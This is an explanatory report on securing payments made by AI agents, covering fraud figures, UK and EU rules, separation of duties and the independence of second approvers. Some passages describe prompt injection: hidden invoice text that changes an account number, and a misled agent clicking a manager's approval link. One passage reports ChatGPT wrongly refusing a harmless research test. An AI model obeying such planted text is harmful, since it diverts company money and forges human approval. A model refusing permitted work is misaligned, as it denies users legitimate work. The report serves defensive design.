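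Banking figures give a closer comparison, because a thief who gets into a bank account also gives instructions to a system that trusts the login. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks and finance companies, puts losses from such remote banking fraud at £104.4 million in 2025, down 27% from the year before and the lowest total since 2014. Banks stopped another £240.2 million, about 70% of what criminals tried to take this way. But losses rose to £56.2 million in the first half of 2026, up 15% on a year earlier, and the number of cases rose 38%, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, a news report on the trade body's half-year figures.

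Stronger identity checks can work against an impostor, depending on when they happen. A check at the start of the day doesn't help if the thief takes over an open session at noon. The passkey tap that Vuppala recommends for riskier requests happens at the moment of approval and requires something the thief may not have. It also alerts the real employee, whose phone shows a payment they never asked for, though an employee who approves requests out of habit could still let it through.

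One-time codes are weaker because a person can give them away. UK Finance reports that criminals persuade card holders to reveal these codes, then use them to make purchases or add the card to a digital wallet. The check works as designed, but the bank has mistaken the criminal for the card holder.

A finance manager or security reviewer can catch an impostor too, provided they don't check through the stolen account, where the thief can answer a company chat message asking whether the payment is genuine. Phoning the employee or walking to their desk would settle the question in a minute.

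### Deceived users

A fraudster can get an employee to make a payment without stealing the employee's password. They might set up a company, offer machine parts at a good price and send a professional invoice. The employee tells the agent to pay, reads the approval request carefully and finds the right name, amount and account number. If the system asks whether the employee really wants to pay this supplier, the employee will truthfully say yes.

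Banks call this authorised push payment fraud. UK Finance defines it as tricking someone into authorising a payment that goes to the wrong recipient or serves a fraudulent purpose. In 2025, British victims lost £576.4 million to it in 248,070 cases, and losses were 19% higher than in 2024. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, according to The Paypers.

Businesses and other organisations accounted for 7,504 of the 2025 cases, 13% more than the year before, although their losses fell by 11% to £75.6 million. That comes to about £10,100 a case, compared with £2,100 for individuals. Organisations also got back a smaller share of their money, 46% compared with 64% for individuals.

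UK Finance sorts these frauds into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone genuine but sends the money to a criminal, for example because the criminal has changed the bank details on a supplier's invoice. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the company they meant to pay, but the company is fraudulent. A reviewer can catch a redirected payment by phoning the supplier on a number from an independent source, but a sham supplier will confirm its own account number. To expose a sham supplier, the reviewer needs evidence that the supplier doesn't control, such as its history in the company register or the word of a colleague in the department that supposedly ordered the parts.

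Losses from invoice fraud and from CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as the victim's boss, fell to record lows in 2025, which UK Finance credits to prevention work and better public awareness. But purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods or services that never arrive, reached a record high. They made up more than half of the cases involving organisations, though only 15% of the money those organisations lost. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026) reports that criminals offering non-existent goods, services or investments also caused most of the rise in losses in early 2026. A company that only verifies account numbers is therefore protecting itself against the types of fraud that have been declining.

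UK Finance says the overall rise happened because better authentication and fraud detection push criminals towards manipulating people into paying. The figures fit this only loosely. Remote banking losses fell in 2025 while losses from approved payments rose, but both rose in the first half of 2026. The trade body also wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention, so it has an interest in stressing what happens before a payment reaches a bank. Whatever the cause, an identity check can't protect a company from a genuine employee's mistake.

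### How British banks delay payments that customers have approved

British law deals with this by letting a bank hold a payment after the customer has approved it. Banks must normally credit the payee's account by the end of the next business day. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, allow a delay until the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. According to HM Treasury's explanatory memorandum, reproduced by Better Regulation, this adds up to 72 hours to the usual limit.

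The bank can delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, not just because the payment is large or unusual. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It may delay only to contact the payer or another relevant party and decide whether to go ahead, and only for as long as that takes.

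By the same next-day deadline, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs, unless the law forbids telling them. If it receives an order on a Monday, it has until the end of Tuesday to find its grounds and notify the customer, and until the end of Friday to finish, assuming there are no public holidays. It must also cover any charges or interest that the delay costs the customer, whether or not it eventually makes the payment.

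An operator could borrow a good deal from this. The hold has a stated reason and deadline, the user learns why it is happening, and the party that causes the delay pays for it. Permission to contact someone other than the payer is especially useful, since the fraudster has already convinced the payer.

UK Finance gives an example from a separate scheme, the Banking Protocol, which trains branch staff to recognise signs of fraud and alert the police. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering came into a branch after the roofers asked for another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who arrested two people waiting outside in a van. The customers described the company as very pushy, so if a clerk had only asked "Do you want to make this payment?", they might well have said yes. UK Finance estimates that the scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses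 in 2025. An employee who pays through an agent never meets a clerk, so the company has to decide who will question the payment.

The delay power best suits cases where the user has been deceived. The bank can't use it to delay a payment if the account holder is the fraudster. It may cover a dishonest employee who uses the company's account, because the payer is arguably the company. The rule applies only to sterling payments within the UK. It wouldn't cover the 48,000 euros, so a hold inside the company may be the last chance to stop that payment.

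The effect of the delays is hard to measure. Losses from approved payments rose in 2025, the first full year of the rule, but UK Finance counts only cases in which the victim lost money, so its figures leave out the payments that banks stopped. The rule also took effect in the same month, October 2024, as a requirement that banks reimburse many victims, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the liability. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review, published by the Payment Systems Regulator in July 2026, which found that the reimbursement policy had reduced fraud losses in its first year.

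That finding and UK Finance's rising totals can both be right, because the reimbursement rules cover domestic payments by individuals, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000, while UK Finance counts businesses of every size and payments abroad. The review also supports considering who bears the loss when choosing who approves a payment. Banks can stop a payment, and many now bear part of the loss if they don't, but when the accounts employee approves a fraudulent one, the loss falls almost entirely on the company.

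### When the agent is deceived instead

A criminal who sends the accounts department a fraudulent invoice can try to deceive either the employee or the agent. The visible text might claim that the company owes money for parts that never existed, which the employee may believe. Or the invoice might contain a hidden line, meant for the agent, that changes a real supplier's account number.

An honest user can detect the hidden line's effect because the account number in the request no longer matches the one printed on the invoice. But they may not check, since volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues missed some harmful requests even on the clearest screen.

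Stronger identity checks don't help when an agent has been misled, because they verify who the employee is, and the false instruction came in with the invoice. A passkey tap for approval can even make matters worse if the company treats it as proof that the employee chose the attacker's account number.

A reviewer doesn't always need to work out who has been deceived, because the choice of check depends on what could be false about the payment. If a fraudster has changed a genuine supplier's account number, a call to the supplier will expose the change, whether it misled the agent or the employee. The call won't help in either case if the supplier is a sham.

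### Who the designers of permission systems expect to attack

Most designers of permission systems have planned for a misled agent. Michael and Roesner reviewed proposals that let individual users set permissions for their agents. They searched between April and early June 2026, following citations from influential papers and existing surveys. They found 30 candidates and kept the 21 that dealt with tool-using agents and described a concrete way to set permissions for each user. Eight of those had passed peer review, 12 were preprints, and one was open-source software with no paper.

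They read each of the 21 in depth and recorded its threat model, meaning the attackers and harms its designers set out to defend against. Six had no stated threat model. Ten treated the agent as well-meaning but fallible, because it might follow injected text or make things up. Six were designed to defend against untrustworthy outside tools, two against outside data alone, and one against the company that provides the agent. These categories overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 21.

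Michael and Roesner write that only one of 21 systems, GuardAgent, addresses malicious users. Their detailed table lists GuardAgent among the six systems without a threat model. Both can be true, since designers can restrict what users may do without writing down which attackers they have in mind. But the missing threat model makes the finding less solid, as does the fact that the first author did most of the classification.

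The survey's selection of systems also explains part of the result. It left out systems that apply the same rules to every user, which is where a company would normally put restrictions on its own staff. ScopeGate, for instance, refuses a payment above its ceiling even if the employee wants it. The survey therefore shows that designers who let users set the permissions nearly always assume those users are honest, but not that security researchers in general ignore dishonest users. A company that adopts a system with user-set permissions for its accounts department gets some protection from misled agents and probably very little from dishonest employees.

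Michael and Roesner draw a related distinction between permissions and intent alignment, the goal of making an agent do what its user wants. Permissions can serve that goal, but sometimes they have to work against it, as when a customer wants something the company should refuse. This is a useful correction to the case for asking users made by Wang and colleagues, who are right that only the user can say what they want. A company may know what the user wants and still need to prevent it.

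The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, four of which asked the user for approval at least some of the time. In one test, the researchers told ChatGPT to send an email whose text imitated a prompt injection, and ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. So a provider can overrule a user who clearly wants an action. This was a false refusal, because the two researchers were running a harmless test. Some automated reviewers instead treat a user's clear wish as permission.

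### Are such users too rare to matter?

An operator might object that very few users are malicious, and that an employee who wanted to steal would find a way to do it without the agent. Both points have some force.

Good figures on malicious users of agents are hard to find. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, tags Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with 37 designations of the same kind as GTG-1002. This suggests that GTG-1002 was far from the only case. But the count covers only what one provider caught and chose to publish, and it can't give a rate without the total number of users, so malicious users could still be a tiny fraction of the total.

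Even rare fraud can justify a second approver when it is concentrated in a few kinds of action. As an invented example, suppose a company's payments are worth 48,000 euros each and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. The expected loss is 4.80 euros per payment, which wouldn't cover a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But if all the fraud happens in first payments to new suppliers, and these are 2% of the total, one in 200 of them is fraudulent and the expected loss on each is 240 euros. The company might then reasonably let employees approve routine payments alone and still want someone else to check the first payment to a new supplier.

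The objection is weaker for deceived users. Any honest employee can be deceived, so even a company that trusts its staff completely has to allow for people who might try to deceive them. The 7,504 cases among British organisations in 2025 include only those in which money was lost.

An agent can let a malicious user do harm on a larger scale, or do harm that would be impossible without it. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools, so its members could presumably have broken into some of their targets without an agent. The agent let them work on a larger scale, making thousands of requests and, at its peak, several per second. Anthropic expects that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks of this size. A customer who abuses a support agent usually gains access to company systems that they could not otherwise reach.

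Employees fall somewhere in between. If an employee can release only 10,000 euros by hand but the company's bank accepts the agent's credential for 48,000, the agent makes a larger theft possible. An employee who can already release 50,000 euros through the ordinary payment form gains almost nothing from the agent. Requiring a second approval only for the agent's payments wouldn't stop that employee, who could use the form instead. The company would need to apply the same check to a new supplier however the payment begins.

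## What makes a second approver independent

Separation of duties is the rule that no one may complete a sensitive task alone. Accountants applied it to cheques and ledgers long before companies had computers, and it is the usual defence against an employee who might steal or be deceived. Under this rule, someone other than the employee who requested the 48,000 euro payment must also approve it.

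A second approver is independent if neither the requester nor the agent controls them and their errors are not tied to those of either. A finance manager who approves whatever an employee sends adds almost no protection, and one who relies on the same false invoice as the employee adds little more.

### From two keys to two people

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. Under one of them, separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Once they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command. Its glossary also defines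 a "prescript", which is similar to a hold. This is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether they need it.

The principle covers any two conditions that must both be met, even if one person can meet both. An employee who types a password and then taps a passkey holds both keys, so a dishonest employee can still act alone.

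David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the accountants' version into computer security in 1987. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that military systems mainly guard against disclosure, whereas businesses worry more about whether their records are correct. In one of their examples, a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, and others record the invoice and authorise the payment. If one person can do all of this, they can order goods from a company that doesn't exist and pay for them, and the books will still balance.

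Splitting the work this way could expose the sham supplier in the accounts department. Most of the protection comes from the warehouse worker, who can see that no machine parts have arrived. Another person reading the same invoice would add much less. The warehouse check works only if the company pays after delivery, so a fraudster has good reason to ask for payment in advance.

Clark and Wilson also turned the idea into rules for software. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of a user, a program and the data that the program may change. In the accounts department, the list might let the employee prepare supplier payments and the finance manager release them. Whoever can change the list may not run the programs on it. Otherwise, an employee who administered the payment system could add themselves as an approver. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy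 in Computer Information Systems* covers a three-day meeting that specialists held in response to their paper that October.

Banks call second approval maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and another, the checker, confirms it before it goes through. An organization can assign these roles for each transaction instead of fixing them by job. A clerk may then prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for a colleague's voucher, but may not issue the cheque for their own. This arrangement, called dynamic separation of duty, lets the members of a small accounts team check each other's payments.

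Nash and Poland gave an example of such a policy. Businesses used it and software could apply it efficiently, but the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria could not enforce it on their own. Nash and Poland also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duty, but the product met neither the government's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

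When an employee asks an agent to make a payment, the employee is still the maker, even though the agent fills in the form. The employee's approval is therefore a self-approval, and the checker has to be someone else. Counting the agent as the maker and the employee as the checker is reasonable for catching the agent's mistakes but not for preventing fraud, since the payment exists only because the employee asked for it.

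### Four tests of independence

An independent approver should be a different person from the requester, have a different interest in the outcome, use a different source of information, and answer through a channel that neither the requester nor the agent controls. Many approvers meet only some of these conditions.

Software can check that the second approver is a different person by comparing the two user accounts, but one person may control both. For example, an employee may know the password to a shared team account, or a finance manager going on leave may have delegated their approval rights to the employee.

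An approver's independence is harder to judge when they edit the request. Suppose the finance manager notices that the payment should be 48,500 euros, corrects the amount and releases it. Two people have handled the payment, but only the manager has seen the final figure. If the manager changes the account number instead, they have effectively created a new payment and approved it alone. The safest rule is to treat any change to the payee, account or amount as a new request from whoever made the change. Someone else then has to approve it, and for a simple correction that could be the employee.

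It is difficult for a second approver to have a different interest from the requester when the requester is their boss. Suppose the finance director asked for the payment and a junior accountant has to approve it. The accountant is a different person and may have studied every document, but the director decides the accountant's pay and promotion. The accountant will probably still point out a mistyped account number, because the director wants to know about it, but refusing a payment the director is determined to make takes much more courage.

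*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Owners and executives were responsible in 16% of cases, with a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Owners and executives received no internal punishment in 12% of their cases, compared with 2% for employees. An accountant who expects an accused director to stay in the job has a good reason to keep quiet. The director's payments should therefore go for approval to someone whose career the director doesn't control, such as another director or an internal auditor who reports to the board.

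Equals can also have overlapping interests. A production manager waiting for the machine parts wants the payment to go through as much as the employee does. Two colleagues who approve each other's requests all day both save time by being lenient.

An independent approver needs a source of information other than the agent's account. This is the condition operators can most easily overlook, because an honest, senior reviewer may still know only what the agent wrote. Suppose a security reviewer sees the message "Payment to new machine-parts supplier, invoice checked". If hidden text in the invoice has misled the agent, the message will probably contain the same error. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that approvers judge far better when they see the actual call rather than the agent's description, although its approvers were language models and simulations,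 not people.

Even the actual call doesn't show whether the supplier is real, so the reviewer also needs at least one fact that neither the requester nor the supplier provided, such as a delivery record from the warehouse. The reviewer should still be able to ask the employee, who knows why they chose this supplier, and then check the explanation elsewhere.

Approvers can also rely too much on each other. If the finance manager has already approved the payment, the security reviewer may assume that the manager looked up the supplier, while the manager assumed that the reviewer would. An operator can reduce this risk by assigning each of them a specific check and asking for the result.

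Finally, the approver's answer has to reach the system without passing through anything the requester or agent can alter. Suppose the finance manager approves payments by clicking a link in an email, and the company has given the agent access to the manager's mailbox to sort invoices. An agent misled by planted text could open the email and click the link, and the log would record the click as the manager's approval.

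Independence is harder to ensure when an IT administrator asks an agent to buy equipment. The approval request goes to the finance manager's phone, which the administrator can't access, but the administrator may be able to reset the manager's login or edit the list of approvers. Somebody has to administer the system, so a company can't remove this power completely. It can follow Clark and Wilson by not letting administrators request or approve payments. A company too small for that can require a second administrator to confirm any change to the approvers.

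The channel includes the approval screen. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion article by Gervais, the founder of a technology company, recommends taking the important details on the screen from the same structured description that the system will enforce. The agent may then explain its recommendation but can't change the payment's destination without triggering a new decision. Gervais also warns against treating a fingerprint or face match as approval. A match may identify the finance manager, but someone could have replayed an old sample, and even a fresh one doesn't prove that the manager agreed to this payment.

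### What a second approval is worth

The value of a second approver depends on how often each approver makes mistakes and whether they make them on the same requests. The error rates in this part are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose an honest user falsely approves 30% of harmful actions and a security reviewer falsely approves 20%. If both must approve and their errors are independent, the share of harmful actions that pass is:

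0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%

Now suppose that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means that one person's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. For error rates *p* and *q* and correlation *r*, the share that passes is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). With these figures, that gives:

0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.15, or about 15%

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the user wrongly approves 300. Of two reviewers who are equally accurate overall, the one whose errors are independent of the user's misses 60 of those 300, while the one whose errors are correlated with the user's misses about 152.

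With these error rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.76. At that maximum, 20% of harmful actions pass, because the user also approves every harmful action that the reviewer approves. The company would catch just as many by asking the reviewer alone.

An approver who passes all four tests will probably still share some errors with the user, even if the two never communicate, because a skilful forgery is more likely than a crude one to fool anyone who sees it. A separate source of information helps because the quality of the forgery then matters less. For example, checking whether a crate is in the warehouse gives the same result however convincing the invoice is.

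The company also has to decide how to combine the two answers. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of screening investment projects when individuals sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

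The same trade-off applies to held actions. Suppose the user refuses 2% of legitimate actions and the reviewer refuses 10%. If both must approve and their errors are independent, 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of legitimate actions pass, and the company refuses the other 11.8%. The table compares the possible rules using these illustrative rates.

| Who must approve | Harmful actions that pass, independent errors | Harmful actions that pass, correlation of 0.5 | Harmful actions that pass if the user is the attacker | Legitimate actions refused, independent errors |
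|---|---|---|---|---|
| User only | 30% | 30% | 100% | 2% |
| Reviewer only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 6% | about 15% | 20% | 11.8% |
| Either | 44% | about 35% | 100% | 0.2% |

If the user is the attacker, they will approve every harmful action, so requiring approval from both the user and the reviewer stops no more harmful actions than requiring the reviewer's alone. The user's approval is still useful when the user is honest.

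Letting either person approve is the worst rule for stopping harmful actions. Few companies would choose it for a large payment, but it is easy to create by accident. If the approval request goes to a chat channel for the whole accounts team and the first answer counts, the employee who asked for the payment can approve it.

The reviewer's 20% miss rate is probably too low an estimate for a determined attacker, who can learn what the reviewer checks and prepare for it. An attacker may also get several attempts. If each has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of five will succeed about 67% of the time. When a reviewer refuses a suspicious payment, the company should therefore look more closely at the same employee's next requests.

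A company that considers refusing 11.8% of legitimate actions too many might add a third approver and require any two of the three to agree. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how much consensus a committee should require and how to weigh better evaluation against its cost. If the third approver is a finance manager with the same error rates as the reviewer, and all three err independently, the two-out-of-three rule would refuse about 1.4% of legitimate actions and pass 13.6% of harmful ones.

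Majority approval is no longer a good compromise when the user is the attacker, because the user supplies one approval and needs only one more. In that case, 36% of harmful actions pass, compared with 20% when the user and reviewer must both approve. A company worried about dishonest requesters shouldn't count the requester's vote towards a majority.

Whether a second approval is worth the extra refusals depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a company holds 10,000 payments of 48,000 euros each for approval, and one in 200 is harmful. If only the user approves them, 15 harmful payments go out and the company refuses 199 legitimate ones. If a reviewer must also approve, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the user's, 3 harmful payments go out and the company refuses about 1,174 legitimate ones. The second approval prevents 576,000 euros in losses but adds about 975 false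 refusals, so it saves money if each of those refusals costs less than about 590 euros, before counting the reviewer's time.

With a correlation of 0.5, the company avoids only about 356,000 euros in losses, and the break-even cost of a refusal falls to about 365 euros. A false refusal may cost very little if the employee can supply a missing document and try again an hour later, but far more if the factory has stopped for lack of parts.

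### When the approvers work together

Requiring both the employee and the finance manager to approve a payment does not prevent theft if they are stealing together. In ACFE's survey, one person acted alone in 51% of fraud cases, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people were involved in 18% of cases, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31%, with a median loss of $324,000. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because people working together can more easily get around controls.

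The figures fit that explanation but can't prove it. Large frauds may need more people. Senior staff may also be more likely to have accomplices and have access to more money. The amounts also vary widely within each group. A quarter of the frauds by one person cost at least $250,000, twice the median for frauds by two people.

ACFE's survey also can't give the share of all fraud that involves collusion. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so small frauds are probably underrepresented. It accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure of having identified the culprits, which leaves out conspiracies that nobody discovered. The breakdown by number of culprits also doesn't compare companies that require a second approval with companies that don't, and it can't include frauds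 that a second approver prevented.

A second approval probably still deters some theft, because an employee who needs the manager's help to steal has to ask for it, and the manager might report them. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and 55% of the tips came from employees.

A company can make recruitment harder by choosing the approver at random, as Clark and Wilson recommended. Suppose one of the five reviewers who could handle the payment is the employee's accomplice. The payment is certain to pass if the employee can choose the reviewer, but the chance falls to 36% if the company chooses at random and the honest reviewers miss 20% of harmful payments. Random selection works only if the employee can't withdraw the request and resubmit it until the accomplice is chosen.

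The accomplice may also be outside the company. When ACFE asked who else took part, other employees made up 48% of the answers and vendors 29%. The median loss was $240,000 when a vendor was involved and $200,000 when another employee was.

Suppose the employee has agreed with a real supplier to inflate an invoice and share the difference. The finance manager is honest, so the company still has an independent approver, but if the manager phones the supplier, the supplier will confirm the false amount. The manager would have to compare the price with other quotations or ask the warehouse what arrived. Collusion with a supplier therefore makes one source of information unreliable, but the second approver can still catch the fraud by other means unless the two approvers are colluding.

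### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires approval by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan at a login. EU or national law may also waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

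The article requires two different people, and the word "separately" suggests that each should reach their own judgement. It doesn't restrict their interests or sources of information, so two colleagues could satisfy it by looking at the same pair of photographs. The Act's introductory text also allows the person using the system to be one of the two. In the accounts department, that would be like counting the employee who requested a payment as one of the two people who approve it.

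Article 26(2) covers high-risk AI systems more generally and requires organisations that use them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't require the overseer to be independent of the person who requested an action. The authority requirement may still help when a subordinate has to check a boss's request, since an accountant who can't safely refuse a payment the director requested arguably lacks the authority to oversee it.

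Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so the accounts department can use these articles as models but probably won't have to follow them.

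European payment law is closer to the example. Article 5 of the EU's rules on strong customer authentication applies to certain remote electronic payments. As Gervais summarises it, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. An employee's approval of 48,000 euros for the new supplier therefore couldn't release 60,000 euros or pay someone else.

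This rule ties the approval to a particular payment, but it doesn't require a second person to approve it or anyone to investigate the payee, so it wouldn't stop a deceived employee from paying a sham supplier. If planted text had changed the account number before the employee approved the payment, the code could be tied to the wrong account.

Gervais argues that the same principle should apply to agents and be tested. A company can change the destination after a valid approval and check that the system refuses the altered action. It can then try to use one approval for two transfers. If two people must approve, the company should run these tests on both approvals, because a finance manager and an employee may otherwise approve different versions of the payment. Both approvals should refer to the same stored amount and account number, and a change to either value should cancel both approvals.

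## What security reviewers and operators can judge, and at what cost

A company can have a security reviewer decide whether held actions go ahead, instead of asking the employee. The reviewer sees requests from many people, knows the company's rules and the methods attackers use, and gains nothing when a payment goes out. These are good reasons to let reviewers decide. But reviewers often don't know what a task is for, they tire just as users do, and they work for the operator, whose interests can conflict with the user's.

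Their clearest advantage is that they see requests from many users. If employees in three offices each ask an agent to pay a different new supplier, each employee sees one ordinary invoice. A reviewer who handles all three requests can notice that the suppliers share a bank account. The reviewer could also spot an employee who splits a payment to stay under a spending limit.

### Manager, system owner and security reviewer

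An operator has to act through particular people, and it is easy to lump three of them together. In the accounts department, the requester's manager is the team leader who hands out the employee's work. The owner of the affected system is the finance manager, who is responsible for the payment system and the money in it. The security reviewer belongs to neither team and looks for fraud and misuse. They can judge different things about the 48,000 euro payment:

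| Person | Intent | Authority | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Can confirm that paying this supplier was part of the employee's work, but not what the employee told the agent | Only up to their own spending limit | May know whether anyone ordered machine parts |
| Finance manager | Only by asking the employee | Yes, can release 48,000 euros | Can spot a duplicate invoice or a price that looks too high |
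| Security reviewer | Only by asking the employee | Can check who has the authority, but doesn't have it | Can investigate the supplier and compare the request with known frauds |

If a rule only requires approval from "a manager", the team leader may approve the 48,000-euro payment because the employee was right to work on it, even though the team leader isn't entitled to spend that much. If the rule only requires approval from a security reviewer, the company may buy parts it can't afford from an honest supplier. In a small company, the finance manager may fill all three roles but will still need to check both the supplier and the budget.

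### What security analysts know about the business

The existing job most like reviewing held actions is probably that of analysts in security operations centres, who watch organisations' networks for attacks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed.

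The 99% in the title is one interviewee's figure. The researchers concluded that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detects something that looks suspicious but has a legitimate explanation. For example, one customer sold a product whose name included "drop table", a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

Held payments would probably produce many benign triggers too, because a first payment to a supplier can be large and urgent for good reasons. An analyst has to know the business to recognise them. One team spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Analysts at another centre were puzzled by a large number of unusual network messages, which came from a new tool that somebody had installed without telling them. The networking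 team, who sat next to them, didn't know about the tool either.

A reviewer could spend an hour investigating a supplier that the employee could explain in one sentence, though a dishonest employee would also have an explanation ready.

Security analysts can't always act on what they find. A lead analyst at a company that monitors other organisations' networks said the team could alert customers but had no authority to shut down communications. A company that wants its security reviewers to stop payments therefore has to give them that authority explicitly.

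Security reviewers gain nothing from the requests they judge, but they have other incentives that can bias their decisions. Alahmadi and colleagues report that analysts at outside firms feel pressure to raise every suspicious alarm because they don't want to look incompetent or risk a fine. Some centres, however, judge analysts by how many cases they close. Reviewers who expect blame only for missed fraud will tend to refuse too much, while a daily quota will tend to make them approve too quickly. The interviews show how these pressures arise but not how common they are, because the researchers recruited participants through senior contacts.

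### Correct decisions with poor explanations

Training helps less than one might expect when analysts have to explain a decision. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at one European security operations centre. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace, using their normal tools.

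The analysts classified the six cases correctly in 60 of their 72 answers, or 83%, but gave a correct explanation in only 22. Two of the cases were real threats, and of the 24 answers to those, 19 were correct, four were wrong and one was blank. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment database. Neither confidence nor experience predicted good explanations, and one analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest.

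Reviewers of held actions need to explain their decisions because other people act on them. If a reviewer correctly refuses the 48,000 euro payment but can't say why, the employee won't know whether to find a missing document or a different supplier. A reviewer who goes by what feels normal is also easier to fool, because a fraudster can study what normal payments look like. The test covered one workplace under time pressure, and some analysts may reason better than they write, so the figures are only a rough guide.

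### Why reviewers miss rare fraud

A third of the cases in that test were real threats, but a payment reviewer might see one fraud in several hundred requests. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people looked for a target in a series of images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%.

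*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. For a payment reviewer, this would mean seeing the same warning signs but demanding stronger evidence before refusing a payment.

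Expertise made no significant difference, even though the professionals studied were radiologists and airport security officers. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. The tasks were also visual. Reading an invoice for anything odd is similar, but a reviewer who phones the supplier to confirm an account number gets a definite answer, however rare fraud is. Companies should therefore give reviewers specific checks to carry out where possible.

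A second reviewer may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of rare cases can make correlated errors, which makes a second approval less independent and therefore less valuable.

Planting test cases looks more promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers then added 50 trials with feedback. About half the students saw a T in half of the added trials, and the rest saw one in every added trial. Both groups found more Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind that appeared more often in the added trials. Airports already do something similar when they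 project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

A company could mix fake invoices into its reviewers' work, provided the system can never pay those invoices. Practice with altered account numbers probably wouldn't help reviewers spot a sham supplier, so the company would need to plant invoices of both kinds. It should tell reviewers which planted invoices they missed, but not confirm every routine approval. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made the bias worse, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was wrong.

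### Tests of people who oversee agents

No published experiment appears to measure how well security reviewers judge held agent actions, though one may exist. The closest studies tested volunteers, developers and other users.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some idea of how much context helps. A security reviewer who sees the exact call but not the user's instruction is much like the volunteers who saw only the values in the call. Volunteers who also saw the instruction and a full log approved fewer harmful requests, but their median decision took 38.6 seconds instead of 23.4. Even with the clearest screen, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests whose harm depended on a link across several earlier steps, the same number as with the log.

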